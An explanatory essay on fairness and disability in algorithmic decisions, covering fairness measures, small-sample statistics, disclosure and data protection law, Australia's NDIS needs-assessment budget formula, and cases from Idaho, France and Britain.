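Individual fairness follows Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Individual justice instead requires a decision-maker to assess each person on their own merits, without generalising from similar people who came before, because, as Aristotle also remarked, general rules cannot deal correctly with everything people do. A model that meets individual fairness still generalises, since it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result, based on what happened to earlier people with those features. Binns concludes that individual fairness is a kind of group fairness with very small groups.

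A designer can still make the measure of similarity account for disadvantage. In Binns's example, a college decides that adversity lowers one group's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points, so it treats a score of 1,500 from that group like a score of 1,600 from another. The employer could similarly add 12 points to the score of anyone who stammers. That would be right for the applicant in the running example, but it would leave someone whose stammer had lowered their score by 25 points at a disadvantage, and give someone who had hardly paused points they didn't need.

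Binns uses examples like the college to show that group and individual measures need not conflict in principle, since either can express the same concern about unjust disadvantage. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) takes this to mean that the ideas behind the two kinds of measure are the same, which goes a little too far. Binns advises asking what injustice is at work in a particular case before choosing a measure. For the video interview, someone would have to find the penalty for pauses first.

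In a later article, *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. The article also identifies two difficulties. Organisations have to reconcile individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination, and they may apply human judgement unevenly, so that only some people get individual attention. An employer that reviews a score only when someone complains would create this inequality, because an applicant who does not know about the penalty for pauses has little reason to complain.

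The case for human judgement is good but limited. If an applicant explains that their pauses come before certain sounds, a recruiter can offer another kind of interview, even if the software has no field for that explanation. But people can also misjudge an applicant, as Mrs Archibald thought her interviewers at Fife Council had.

Adjustments do not require purely individual justice. Tribunals follow earlier cases, and an employer can sensibly start with changes that have helped other people who stammer. But the employer also needs a way to learn about this applicant and the power to change the interview. Language models can now process descriptions of someone's circumstances in ordinary words, so software no longer has to rely on a fixed list of features. This weakens the practical objection that a computer cannot take in unexpected information, but leaves open whether a system trained on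 other people's cases can judge a new one on its merits.

### Is fairness the wrong goal?

Bennett and Keyes think it is a mistake, and "highly dangerous", to centre discussions of AI and disability on fairness. They draw on Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar of information ethics, who finds four limits in the fairness approach. It is meant to raise the position of disadvantaged people without addressing what more powerful people should give up. It needs well-defined traits, it usually deals with one identity at a time, and it covers particular goods, such as jobs, instead of the norms that exclude people throughout their lives.

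Bennett and Keyes give the example of software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Someone analysing its fairness would notice that doctors have diagnosed autism disproportionately in white boys, and might recommend more varied training data. Bennett and Keyes argue that this would not solve the larger problem, because the software would still add technical authority to psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic. An early diagnosis can also expose a child to stigma and harmful treatment, so equal accuracy for girls and boys would not settle whether anyone should use the software.

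Bennett and Keyes's argument is conceptual and relies on two case studies, the other being computer vision for blind people. It is most convincing where a system's purpose is in dispute, and is less helpful to an employer who must assess applicants to fill a vacancy. Bennett and Keyes themselves describe applying a principle of fairness as "an improvement over inaction", and checking selection rates would be a considerable improvement for the ten applicants who stammer.

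Researchers have also documented many harms other than unequal decisions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 76 papers, mostly published between 2019 and 2023, and identified 175 instances of algorithmic harm to disabled people. Only about 10% concerned the allocation of opportunities or resources, such as jobs. In one case, a delivery driver with endometriosis had to take bumpy routes that made her condition worse, because the platform allowed no alternative. In another, gig-work platforms offered disabled workers inaccessible tasks and could lower their ratings if they declined.

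Comparing how many disabled and non-disabled drivers the platform hires would not reveal the bumpy routes. Wang and colleagues argue that quantitative fairness methods usually focus on harms that are easy to measure, such as stereotypes in a model's output or a system that works less well for some users. They say other harms are harder to include because analysts would have to study the power relations around the system.

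Wang and colleagues also warn against treating their percentages as real-world rates. They chose publications about people's experience of using technology, which makes harms to individual users more visible. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was responsible, so the low figure for allocation may partly reflect what researchers can observe.

They identify one pattern specific to disability, in which algorithmic systems lend legitimacy to the medical model by treating disability as a deficiency to detect or cure. A system could do this while meeting every criterion above. Software that classified people as "normal" or "abnormal" with equal accuracy for men and women would satisfy equalised odds for sex, but it would still treat disability as a problem in the person.

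Lundgard divides a principle of justice into a measure of what people should have and a rule for distributing it. Computer scientists tend to merge the two into a single "fairness metric". In demographic parity, for example, the measure is selection and the rule is equality. Most debate about fairness criteria concerns the rule, but Lundgard thinks the measure deserves more attention.

Sen proposed measuring people's capabilities instead of their resources. A resource measure would record that all 1,000 applicants received the same interview and the same time to answer. A capability measure would record whether each applicant was able to show what they could do, and the ten who stammer were not. This is much closer to the social model because it reflects how a person and a setting fit together.

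To use a capability measure, the employer would still have to find out how each applicant would do in a different interview. Lundgard suggests putting the capability approach into practice through a participatory and democratic process, so that the people affected help decide what matters. This would identify barriers better than calculating selection rates, but it would be slower, and people would still disagree about which capabilities an employer should be responsible for.

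Wang takes the more moderate position in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers may apply a method designed for one kind of discrimination to another, but should justify doing so each time. As an example of what can go wrong, Wang describes how one test for stereotypes in language models applied every stereotype to every group. It took the prejudice that women should not work in science and technology and produced the same sentence about Asians, who face no such stereotype.

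Wang's main concern about disability is the variety among disabled people. No single characteristic unites them, so a model that treats them all alike may generalise in harmful ways, and an average may hide harm to some of them. Wang recommends interviewing the people affected to find out which differences matter, especially where groups are too small for statistical analysis.

But Wang also defends general-purpose measures. Adding a disability label to an existing test can reveal harm that nobody had looked for. Measuring disabled people's pay the same way as women's pay can challenge the assumption that disabled people earn less because of their bodies. This is a fair reason not to abandon the standard criteria altogether, even though they are imperfect, since without them there would often be no check at all.

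Wang's approach also reduces the number of subgroups to test, because analysts can choose them by considering what a system does and whom it might harm. For a timed video interview, the employer could start with people who stammer, people who are deaf and people whose faces move in unusual ways, and leave out most other impairments. The employer would still need to find out which applicants belong to those groups, and many of them may have good reasons not to say.

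## Would more data about disabled people help?

When an automated system works badly for disabled people, people usually propose collecting more data about them. With records of more applicants who stammer, an employer could check its interview software more reliably, and the supplier could train the software on a wider range of speech. More data corrects some errors but does little about others, and collecting it creates risks for the people it describes.

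### Failures caused by missing examples

Binns and Kirkham mention vehicle vision systems that cannot recognise wheelchair users, a failure that could kill someone. These systems learn what a pedestrian looks like from labelled images, so if nearly all the labelled pedestrians are on foot, a seated figure may not match any pattern they have learned. The training images may contain too few wheelchair users, or the labellers may not have marked the ones who were there. Developers can add more images of wheelchair users and label them properly.

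More data can help with this problem because the right answer is visible in the picture. A car has to stop for a person in a wheelchair whether or not that person meets a legal definition of disability. The developer does not need anyone's medical history and can photograph volunteers on many streets and in different kinds of weather.

Too few examples can also distort predictions about people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* of a bank that has lent mainly to men. The bank's model concentrates on the patterns that predict repayment among men, so it may underestimate women's chances of repaying, even if the women in the bank's records repaid more often than the men. Adding records of women could make the model fairer and more accurate.

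Something similar could happen in the video interview. Suppose long pauses predict poor job performance among fluent speakers but not among people who stammer. If only ten of 1,000 past candidates stammer, a rule that is wrong about all ten can still be right about 99% of candidates. If 500 of the 1,000 stammer, the same rule is wrong at least half the time, and training will favour a different rule.

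Binns and Kirkham also report Trewin and colleagues' suggestion that systems could send the speech of people who stutter to a recognition model tuned to it. Building that model requires recordings of many people who stutter. If the interview software turns repeated sounds into the wrong words, those recordings would help it score what the applicant actually said.

### How many applicants are enough?

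Now suppose the software selects two of the ten applicants who stammer and 30% of everyone else. The rate for people who stammer is 20%, but chance has a large effect on a figure based on ten people. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of applicants and z is 1.96, a standard formula for the interval is:

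[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For two out of ten, the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. The table shows how it narrows if the observed rate stays at 20%, and how many applicants the employer would need in total if one in 100 of them stammers.

| Applicants who stammer | Selected | 95% interval | Total applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% | 10,000 |
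| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% | 100,000 |

With ten applicants who stammer, the employer cannot tell whether the software selects them at a fifth of the usual rate or at a higher rate than other applicants. With 100 applicants who stammer, the top of the interval is just below 30%, which is fairly good evidence of a gap. A large retailer might receive 10,000 applications in a year, but most employers will receive fewer.

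Combinations of impairments are rarer still. If one applicant in 100 stammers, one in 100 is deaf, and the two are unrelated, then one in 10,000 has both impairments. An employer would need 100,000 applicants to find ten such people. Trewin, whom Binns and Kirkham quote, concludes that gathering a balanced set of training data is harder for disability than for gender, race or age "because there are so many forms and degrees of disability".

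Several employers could pool their records. This would help most if they all used the same interview for similar jobs, so that the larger sample did not mix different settings.

### Rare people as outliers

Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability human rights scholar, challenges the case for more data in *The Limits of Representation*, published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog in July 2026. The article questions the assumptions that more disability data can correct AI bias, that organisations can keep the data safe, and that they can collect representative data while respecting human rights.

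Duell-Piening notes that people use "bias" for several problems. Representative data mainly helps with inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, and helps much less with outputs that repeat stereotypes or with staff who trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

Duell-Piening also quotes Guo and colleagues, who warned in 2019 that fairness problems might be harder to fix for disabled people than for other groups, because people with a particular kind of disability may be a small part of the population. Even when the data includes them, "they may be overlooked as outliers by current AI techniques".

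This can happen in at least two ways. A developer who cleans the data may delete a recording with very long silences, assuming that the microphone failed. If the recording stays in, fitting it may reduce the model's total error so little that the model doesn't learn from it, as with the rule that was right about 99% of candidates. The developer could make each of the ten recordings count 50 times as much, but the model might then learn accidental features of those ten people, such as their accents.

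Guo and colleagues described the techniques of 2019. Developers can now start from models trained on far larger collections of speech, which usually need fewer examples to handle an unfamiliar way of speaking. This weakens the warning for speech recognition, but such models do not help an employer estimate a selection rate from ten applicants.

### People who prefer not to say

Many disabled people do not tell organisations about their disability. Duell-Piening regards this as legitimate and points out that disclosure is riskier and more burdensome for some people than for others. An applicant who stammers may reasonably fear that an employer will use the information to reject them. Meredith Ringel Morris, an accessible technology researcher whom Binns and Kirkham quote, acknowledges that such fears are often justified but warns that withholding the information can make AI systems less inclusive.

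*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares ways of getting sensitive information about people in general. Asking people directly probably gives the most accurate answers, but also the most gaps. Having staff label people from photographs or text fills the gaps with less accurate guesses. Software can guess more cheaply and on a larger scale, with a similar loss of accuracy. Many impairments are invisible in a photograph, so both kinds of guessing are likely to miss many disabled people. Guessing also takes away people's choice about whether to disclose.

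Missing answers can bias a result as well as make it less precise. Suppose 100 applicants stammer, half of them mildly and half severely. The software selects 15 of the 50 with mild stammers and five of the 50 with severe ones, so the true rate is 20%. Those with severe stammers expect the recording to reveal their stammer anyway, so 40 of them disclose it on the form, but only ten of those with mild stammers do. If the people who disclose are selected at the same rate as others with equally severe stammers, the employer will see that the software selected seven of 50, or 14%.

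With ten times as many applicants and the same pattern of disclosure, the figure would still be 14%. The confidence interval would be narrower, so the employer would be more certain of the wrong answer. If people with severe stammers were the ones who didn't disclose them, the employer would overestimate the rate instead.

An employer could get more complete answers by making the question compulsory, but Duell-Piening objects to requiring people to give information that a service does not need. The UN convention recognises disabled people's freedom to make their own choices and obliges governments to consult them closely. Yet the committee that monitors the convention has mainly encouraged collecting disability data to expose discrimination. Respecting choice and exposing discrimination are both reasonable aims, and an anonymous survey with an option not to answer partly meets them.

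### Medical records as a substitute

Organisations that cannot measure disability directly often turn to health data. Duell-Piening explains that such data serves as a proxy for impairment and leaves out the barriers people face. If a public body counted everyone with a relevant diagnosis as disabled, its records would be large and fairly complete, but they would show only what doctors had diagnosed.

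The choice of data source would thus reintroduce the medical model, even if the body's published policy endorsed the social model. More of these records would improve estimates for people with a diagnosis but still miss people who have never seen a specialist.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version the UK kept after leaving the EU also treat information about disability as health data. Health data is one of the "special categories" of personal data, which the law protects more strictly. The fact that an employer uses a timed video interview is not personal data, but a record that a named applicant asked for written questions may be special category data if it reveals a disability.

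### People whom the data identifies

Removing names from data protects people less well if they have a rare condition. In a town of 50,000 people, a condition that affects one person in 10,000 will affect about five. If the file also lists sex and a ten-year age band, only one person may fit. A neighbour could then find that person's benefit claim or job application in a file that contains no names.

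Duell-Piening doubts that some disability data can be made truly anonymous, and gives the example of linking disability with migration background and sexual orientation. Researchers have shown that people can sometimes extract personal data from a trained model, and rare information may be at greater risk. Deleting the original file would not remove that risk.

Protecting applicants' privacy conflicts with the need for detailed data. An analyst who wants to know how the software treats deaf applicants who stammer has to record both facts, which makes those applicants easier to identify. Grouping them with others under "speech or hearing impairment" protects them better but hides the group the analyst wanted to study.

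### Testing a system and deciding a case

Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses special category data needs a lawful basis, as it does for any personal data, and must also meet one of the ten conditions in Article 9. Binns and Kirkham found that these rules make it much easier to use disability data to test a system than to decide someone's case.

An employer that wants to test its interview software could record which applicants stammer and compare their scores with those of other applicants. It usually cannot rely on consent, because an applicant may not feel free to refuse. But UK law can allow employers to collect this kind of data to monitor equality of opportunity. The ICO gives the example of an organisation asking a sample of applicants about their religion to check whether its CV-scoring software disadvantages some of them. The employer could ask about stammering on the same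 basis.

The rules are stricter if the software makes the decision alone and uses the fact that an applicant stammers, for example to disregard their pauses. The employer can then rely on only two Article 9 conditions, explicit consent and substantial public interest. The second covers 23 purposes in UK law, including equality monitoring, but the monitoring provision excludes decisions about a particular person. Another provision lets charities that support people with a particular disability use such data in individual decisions, but an ordinary employer cannot rely on it.

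Equality law may require an employer to use disability data in ways that data protection law forbids. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises that including an applicant's disability status can work better than ignoring it, and could be one way to comply with the duty to make reasonable adjustments. An employer whose system ignores an applicant's stammer may discriminate indirectly, but including it may mean processing the data unlawfully. Binns and Kirkham conclude that in some cases there may be no lawful way to use the system.

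They partly welcome this, because it could stop organisations from relying on inadequate technical fixes, but they would regret it if the law also blocked carefully adjusted systems that disabled people wanted.

The bind applies only in a fairly narrow set of cases. If a recruiter makes the decision, the employer can rely on other legal conditions for using disability data, including its obligations under employment law. An employer also doesn't need disability data to stop scoring everyone's pauses. But leaving disability off the form doesn't always avoid the stricter rules for special category data. The ICO warns that a model may infer such data from other features, and that the rules can then apply even if nobody intended the inference.

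### What has changed since 2021

Binns and Kirkham based their analysis on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced that article. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and according to the ICO, all its data protection provisions are now in force. It relaxes the general restriction on automated decisions, but the bind remains in the UK because the Act keeps a stricter rule for important decisions that use special category data. A manager who approves every score without looking would not free the employer from that rule, because the Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement.

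The EU has made it easier to test for bias. Its AI Act of 2024 allowed only providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to process special category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026.

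Article 4a allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that member states' governments restored the strict necessity test during negotiations. The organisation must limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a does not oblige anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

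Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop employers from pooling their records, the obvious way to get from ten applicants to 100. The deletion rule could make it harder to repeat the check a year later. Duell-Piening raised a more basic objection a week before the EU published the regulation, arguing that an organisation can hardly call sensitive data necessary for correcting bias if the data will not correct it. This is convincing for very rare conditions but weaker for the vision system, where more examples probably would correct the bias. Even there, photographs of consenting volunteers might make the special permission unnecessary.

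Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR, so it does not remove the restriction on using disability in an automated decision. In November 2025, the European Commission published a separate proposal, usually just called the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR itself. It would create an exception for special category data in AI development. According to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, the exception would apply only where an organisation does not aim to process such data and some remains anyway. An employer that deliberately collected disability data could not rely on the exception.

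The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise in the Council appeared to have dropped them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow that definition, which could have taken some files about identifiable disabled people outside the GDPR.

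None of this is law yet. The final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees on its position. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was divided.

### Errors that more data would leave

In the video interview, more recordings would reduce mistakes in recognising stammered speech. They could also help train the software to treat pauses as a poor guide to job performance for people who stammer, provided the supplier had accurate evidence of that performance. More applicants would let the employer estimate the selection rate more precisely, although it takes about 100 times as many people to make the confidence interval a tenth as wide.

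More evidence of performance makes matters worse if that evidence is unfair. The ICO treats past discrimination and having too few examples as separate causes of unfair results. A thousand more ratings like those of the telephone sales team would reinforce the pattern. The employer would have to correct the ratings or find another measure of performance.

Collecting more data of the same kind also doesn't fix the error from non-disclosure, since people who don't disclose a mild stammer will be missing from a larger dataset too. Recordings made only in timed video interviews can't show how applicants would do without the timer. Duell-Piening worries that faith in representative data gives organisations no incentive to change their practices. An employer would learn more about whether the timer was the problem by letting a few people who stammer answer untimed than by spending years collecting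 timed recordings of them.

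## What happens when algorithms allocate disability support?

An employer can sometimes remove a barrier without finding out who is disabled, for instance by no longer scoring pauses. But an agency that pays for disability support has to decide how much help each person needs. Agencies usually rely on a functional assessment, which is a scored questionnaire or interview about what someone can do and what help they need. In some places, a formula then converts the scores into an amount of money.

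Australia is preparing to use algorithms to allocate disability support nationally through its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme, which gives people with permanent and significant disabilities individual budgets for support workers, therapy, equipment and changes to their homes. The new method will set funding for 800,000 people, according to *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026).

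### Law, plans and current practice

In 2024 the Australian Parliament changed the law so that a standard assessment and a fixed method of calculation could replace the current way of setting disability support budgets. The government calls this "new framework planning". Adults will start moving to it in April 2027 and the last should move by December 2030, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's consultation paper *New Framework Planning Rules* (August 2026).

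Parliament passed a further Act on 19 August 2026. According to NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), some of the Act's changes have already taken effect. *New NDIS changes passed parliament*, a guide from Mable, an online platform for support workers, lists a new test for applicants from January 2028 that will consider what people can do as well as their diagnosis.

| Status in early December 2026 | Measures |
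|---|---|
| In use | Planning meetings with NDIA staff; tighter rules on asking for an early reassessment; cuts to two budget categories |
| In law, but not yet operating | The power to use the new assessment and budget method; an end to automatic carry-over of unused funds (February 2027); the new test for applicants (January 2028) |
| Planned | The detailed rules, including the budget calculations and the grounds for a replacement assessment |

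For now, a delegate (an NDIA employee who can approve plans) asks each participant a series of questions. Participants bring reports about the support they need, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Step 2 the support needs assessment* (2026).

Software already contributes to these plans. In *United against algorithms*, van Toorn (2024) reports that the NDIA classifies people by diagnosis and demographic details to produce an initial funding package, which caseworkers can adjust. There are signs that caseworkers often leave the package unchanged because they lack training and resources, though van Toorn gives no figure for how often. The government has denied that any "massive algorithm program" underlies the scheme.

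The Justice and Equity Centre, a law centre, makes a related complaint in its *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026). It objects that the NDIA records diagnoses and uses them to set funding, but lists only broad categories of impairment in the notices it sends participants. If this is right, the current method starts close to the medical model and relies on the planning meeting to supply everything else.

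Since 1 October 2026, the NDIA has also cut funding for social, economic and community participation, and for improving daily living skills, whenever it creates or reassesses a plan. NDIA's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) lists help with eating, dressing and toileting as exempt, along with home modifications and mobility equipment. Participants cannot ask for a review of the cut itself, but they can request a new plan if their abilities, living arrangements or unpaid support have changed significantly.

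People who receive 24-hour support can use a separate route, but only if their budget for daily life, housing and participation is at least $215,030. This threshold applies however inaccessible their neighbourhood is.

### Questions about the person and the home

The new assessment is based on the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), which the Centre for Disability Studies in Sydney owns. The NDIA will use a customised version with an added questionnaire about people's circumstances. According to the Centre for Disability Studies' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), nobody outside the agency can obtain the customised tool. Outsiders have to judge it from I-CAN and what the government publishes.

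An NDIA assessor will interview the participant and complete a report. The assessment has four parts:

| Part | Contents | Person or surroundings? |
|---|---|---|
| Core needs assessment | 54 topics in 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care, communication and physical health | Mainly the person, as they live now |
| Personal and environmental circumstances questionnaire | Living arrangements, unpaid carers, education, work, equipment and home modifications | Mainly the home and carers |
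| Targeted assessments | 23 specialised assessments, on subjects such as epilepsy, mobility equipment and home modifications | Both, where a participant needs them |
| Assessed categories of support | Rules for turning the answers into types of support | Neither, since it asks no new questions |

The government has published a sample report on an invented man called John Smith, NDIA's *Your support needs assessment report*. For each topic, the assessor records how often he needs support, from never (0) to daily (3), and how much, from independent (0) to extensive (4). Some of his scores are:

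| Topic | How often | How much | Assessor's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers and positioning | Daily (3) | Managed (1) | Uses a grab rail to get on and off the toilet |
| Carrying and handling objects | Weekly (2) | Minor (2) | Supporters help with jars and some packaging |
| Walking and moving | Never (0) | Independent (0) | Gets around on his own at home and outside |
| Transport | Daily (3) | Extensive (4) | Staff from a support service drive him in a van |

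These scores describe needs, which are a better starting point than a diagnosis. When NDIA (2025) announced the tool, it promised to focus on support needs instead of functional impairments. Needs depend on surroundings. John would presumably score higher than 1 in a bathroom without a grab rail.

But the scores do not show how much of a difficulty comes from the person and how much from the setting. The rail appears again in a list of John's equipment, but it has no score of its own. The World Health Organization's classification, on which I-CAN draws, lets an assessor grade a barrier or an aid directly. The score for jars is recorded as John's, although easier-to-open packaging might reduce it. His 4 for transport does not show whether he could use an accessible bus if one ran past his house.

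The added questionnaire deals mostly with the home and the people in it. Outside the home, the sample report records how remote John's address is, listing it as a major city. It has no field for steps at the local shops or for how shop staff treat him.

### From scores to a budget

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing plans to divide funding into 18 categories, each with its own method of calculation. Complex home modifications will need quotes, a manual wheelchair may have a set market price, and behaviour support will have fixed funding levels. Participants can usually move money freely between eight of the categories, but they must spend money in the other ten on a stated purpose.

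For help at home, the calculation will depend on hours. The department has promised to release the details after more testing, but the general structure is:

funding = (hours of need × hourly price) − reduction for unpaid help + any addition for remoteness

In an invented example, an assessment finds that someone needs 30 hours of help a week at $70 an hour, or $2,100. If the agency decides that the person's brother will cover ten of those hours, the weekly budget falls to $1,400. The reduction depends on how frequent the unpaid help is and how long it will last.

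The brother is part of the participant's surroundings, so the formula does take some account of them. The reduction is also reasonable, because without it the scheme would pay for help that the participant already has. But if the brother becomes ill, the participant will lack $700 of support a week until the agency changes the plan. CYDA's *What's changing with the NDIS and when?*, a guide from a youth disability organisation, notes that the NDIA will also have to consider possible harm to families who provide unpaid support.

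Staff currently use their discretion to set the amount of support for community life. The department proposes giving eligible participants a default amount instead.

Barriers outside the home matter most for this kind of support. A participant in a town with accessible buses might need a worker for one outing a week, while a participant with the same scores in a town without them might need one for every outing. On the same default amount, the second participant would have fewer outings unless they took money from other flexible supports, such as therapy.

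The NDIS pays to remove some barriers. A health professional can recommend changes to a participant's home or vehicle, and the NDIS then uses a targeted assessment to decide whether to fund them. None of the 18 categories would cover a ramp at the library. Other people use the library too, so an individual budget may be the wrong way to fund a ramp, but the steps remain a barrier for the participant.

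### What staff and tribunals can change

NDIA's *a new way of planning* promises that trained staff who are "real people" will always approve plans, but approving a plan is not the same as choosing the amount. Staff must follow the budget method rules, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* fact sheet on budgets. *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, a blog post by the provider Carevo, cites a Guardian Australia report that staff will be able to accept the generated budget or request a new assessment, but not change the figure.

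Staff will still make some judgements. A delegate will check that the assessment report is complete, consider whether to arrange a replacement, and decide how long the plan lasts and how the participant manages the money. But the formula will largely determine the size of the budget.

A participant who disagrees can ask the NDIA for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. They cannot appeal the assessment on its own, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026). Reviewers and the tribunal can still examine whether the assessment captured the person's needs, and can arrange a replacement for all or part of it. The replacement may raise the assessed needs, lower them or leave them unchanged.

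The tribunal will have the same powers as the delegate and apply the same budget rules. If an assessor overlooked how often the lift in a participant's building breaks down, the tribunal could arrange a replacement assessment that records the extra help the participant needs. If the participant argued that the default amount for community support was too small for a town without accessible buses, the tribunal would presumably have to apply the default.

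### Reasons for a standard assessment

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing argues that planners have no standard way to collect information about people's needs, which has led to inconsistent decisions and more tribunal disputes. It also calls the current approach difficult, costly and slow. Reliance on paid reports favours participants who can afford more of them, and an interview by the agency itself should reduce that reliance. Participants will still need professional reports for most targeted assessments, such as those for home modifications.

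Cost is another reason for reform. The scheme is growing much faster than comparable programmes, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026). The May 2026 budget forecast that the wider reforms would save $37.8 billion over four years, SBS News reported in *NDIS reforms set to become law, but advocates say cuts will cause harm*. Departmental modelling projects that 241,000 participants will leave the scheme by June 2031, almost 145,000 of them with autism or developmental delay, according to a Guardian report relayed by abilityNEWS.

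That projection is about who stays in the scheme, whereas the I-CAN assessment will set budgets for people already in it. Consistency and saving money are also separate aims, because a formula can be equally consistent whether its default amounts are high or low. Once the formula is running, a minister can lower hundreds of thousands of budgets by changing one number in the rules.

### Objections from disabled people's organisations

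In *Needs Assessment Process Systems Validation and Fit for Person* (2025), the Australian Autism Alliance welcomed a single tool for all disabilities and the inclusion of environmental factors, but withheld its endorsement for autistic participants pending better evidence that the tool would work reliably for them. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, went further and objected that nobody had tested the tool's validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people.

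In its *NDIS New Framework Planning Rules Submission* (2026), the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations criticised I-CAN's inadequacies and the use of deficit-based language. OTSi (2026), an occupational therapy society, objected to making a standardised tool central to funding decisions and asked the government to delay until it had published the full draft rules.

The NDIA regards I-CAN as the "gold standard" of needs assessments. Its *Developing a new support needs assessment* cites more than 20 years of development, studies with several disability groups, and more than four years' use of a customised version in a programme for older Australians. An independent researcher disputed the quality of this evidence in a submission to the Senate. According to Weisenberger's summary, the submission shows that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool.

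The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by validation. Studies of the original I-CAN may show that trained assessors using it describe people's needs reliably. They cannot show that assessors using the customised NDIS version do so too, and the Centre for Disability Studies itself stresses that the two tools are different. They also cannot show that the resulting budget pays for enough support, because that depends on calculations that did not exist when researchers studied the original.

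The NDIA is testing those calculations with mock assessments of real participants, and the Centre and the University of Melbourne will continue their research for five years. This is sensible, but the strongest objection is that much of the evidence will arrive after the agency has begun setting budgets with the tool. The critics have not shown that the budgets will be wrong, but the government has not yet published enough for anyone else to check.

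### What a court found wrong in Idaho

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. In the state of Idaho, an assessor scored each person's abilities and needs, and a formula converted the scores into an annual budget. After many budgets fell, participants sued the state in 2012. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret.

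In March 2016 a federal district court found Idaho's formula unreliable and held that the state's system violated the participants' constitutional right to due process. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho branch represented the participants, the state had collected records to build the formula but discarded about two-thirds of them as incomplete or implausible. The remaining records did not represent the people whose budgets the formula would set.

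The court also found that the state gave participants too little explanation of their budgets and no written standards to help them challenge those budgets. The parties later settled, and Idaho agreed to develop a new method for setting budgets.

Australia's plans are better in one respect, because the budget method will be in published rules. But the Idaho ruling did not require a formula to account for barriers. Idaho could have met the court's objections by building its formula on complete records, testing it regularly and explaining it clearly, even if the formula used no information about buses or steps.

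A formula can also fail because of simple programming mistakes. Van Toorn describes how coding errors caused Arkansas's tool for allocating hours of home care to leave out conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Hundreds of people received fewer hours than they should have.

### Disability benefits as a risk factor in France

Some governments also use disability data to decide whom to investigate. Van Toorn reports that fraud detection systems in France and Britain have disproportionately targeted people on disability benefits by giving them higher risk scores.

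France's national family benefits agency, the CNAF, uses a system that scores households on the risk that the agency has overpaid them, and investigators use the scores to choose whom to check. According to Amnesty International, the scored households include more than 32 million people, close to half the population.

In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published code from versions of the scoring algorithm that the CNAF used in the 2010s. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning greater risk. La Quadrature found that receiving the disabled adults' allowance while working was among the factors that raised a score most.

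The factor may well have been predictive, because someone who combines the allowance with a job has to report changing earnings under complicated rules, which creates more chances for mistakes. The social model would locate the problem in the rules and forms. The score instead counted it as a characteristic of the claimant, who then faced more investigations, while the forms stayed just as complicated.

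### Do human assessors do better?

Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability, relies on human assessors. A health professional reports on how the claimant manages 12 activities, such as preparing food and moving around, and an official awards points for each. Daily living and mobility have separate totals, and in each, 8 points qualify the claimant for the standard rate and 12 for the enhanced rate.

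Claimants win roughly two-thirds of the PIP appeals that reach a tribunal hearing, according to recent Ministry of Justice statistics. This rate doesn't represent initial decisions as a whole, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case. Tribunals overturn only around one in 20 of all initial decisions. The real error rate could be higher, since some people with good cases give up before a hearing, but it can't be calculated from appeals alone.

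The appeals also provide little evidence of whether people apply barrier-based criteria well, because PIP hardly uses such criteria. Under its regulations, assessors mostly judge how claimants function in a standard setting rather than the barriers in their own surroundings. For example, the regulations define cooking as heating food at or above waist height, so a claimant who cannot bend down to a low oven gets no points for that difficulty.

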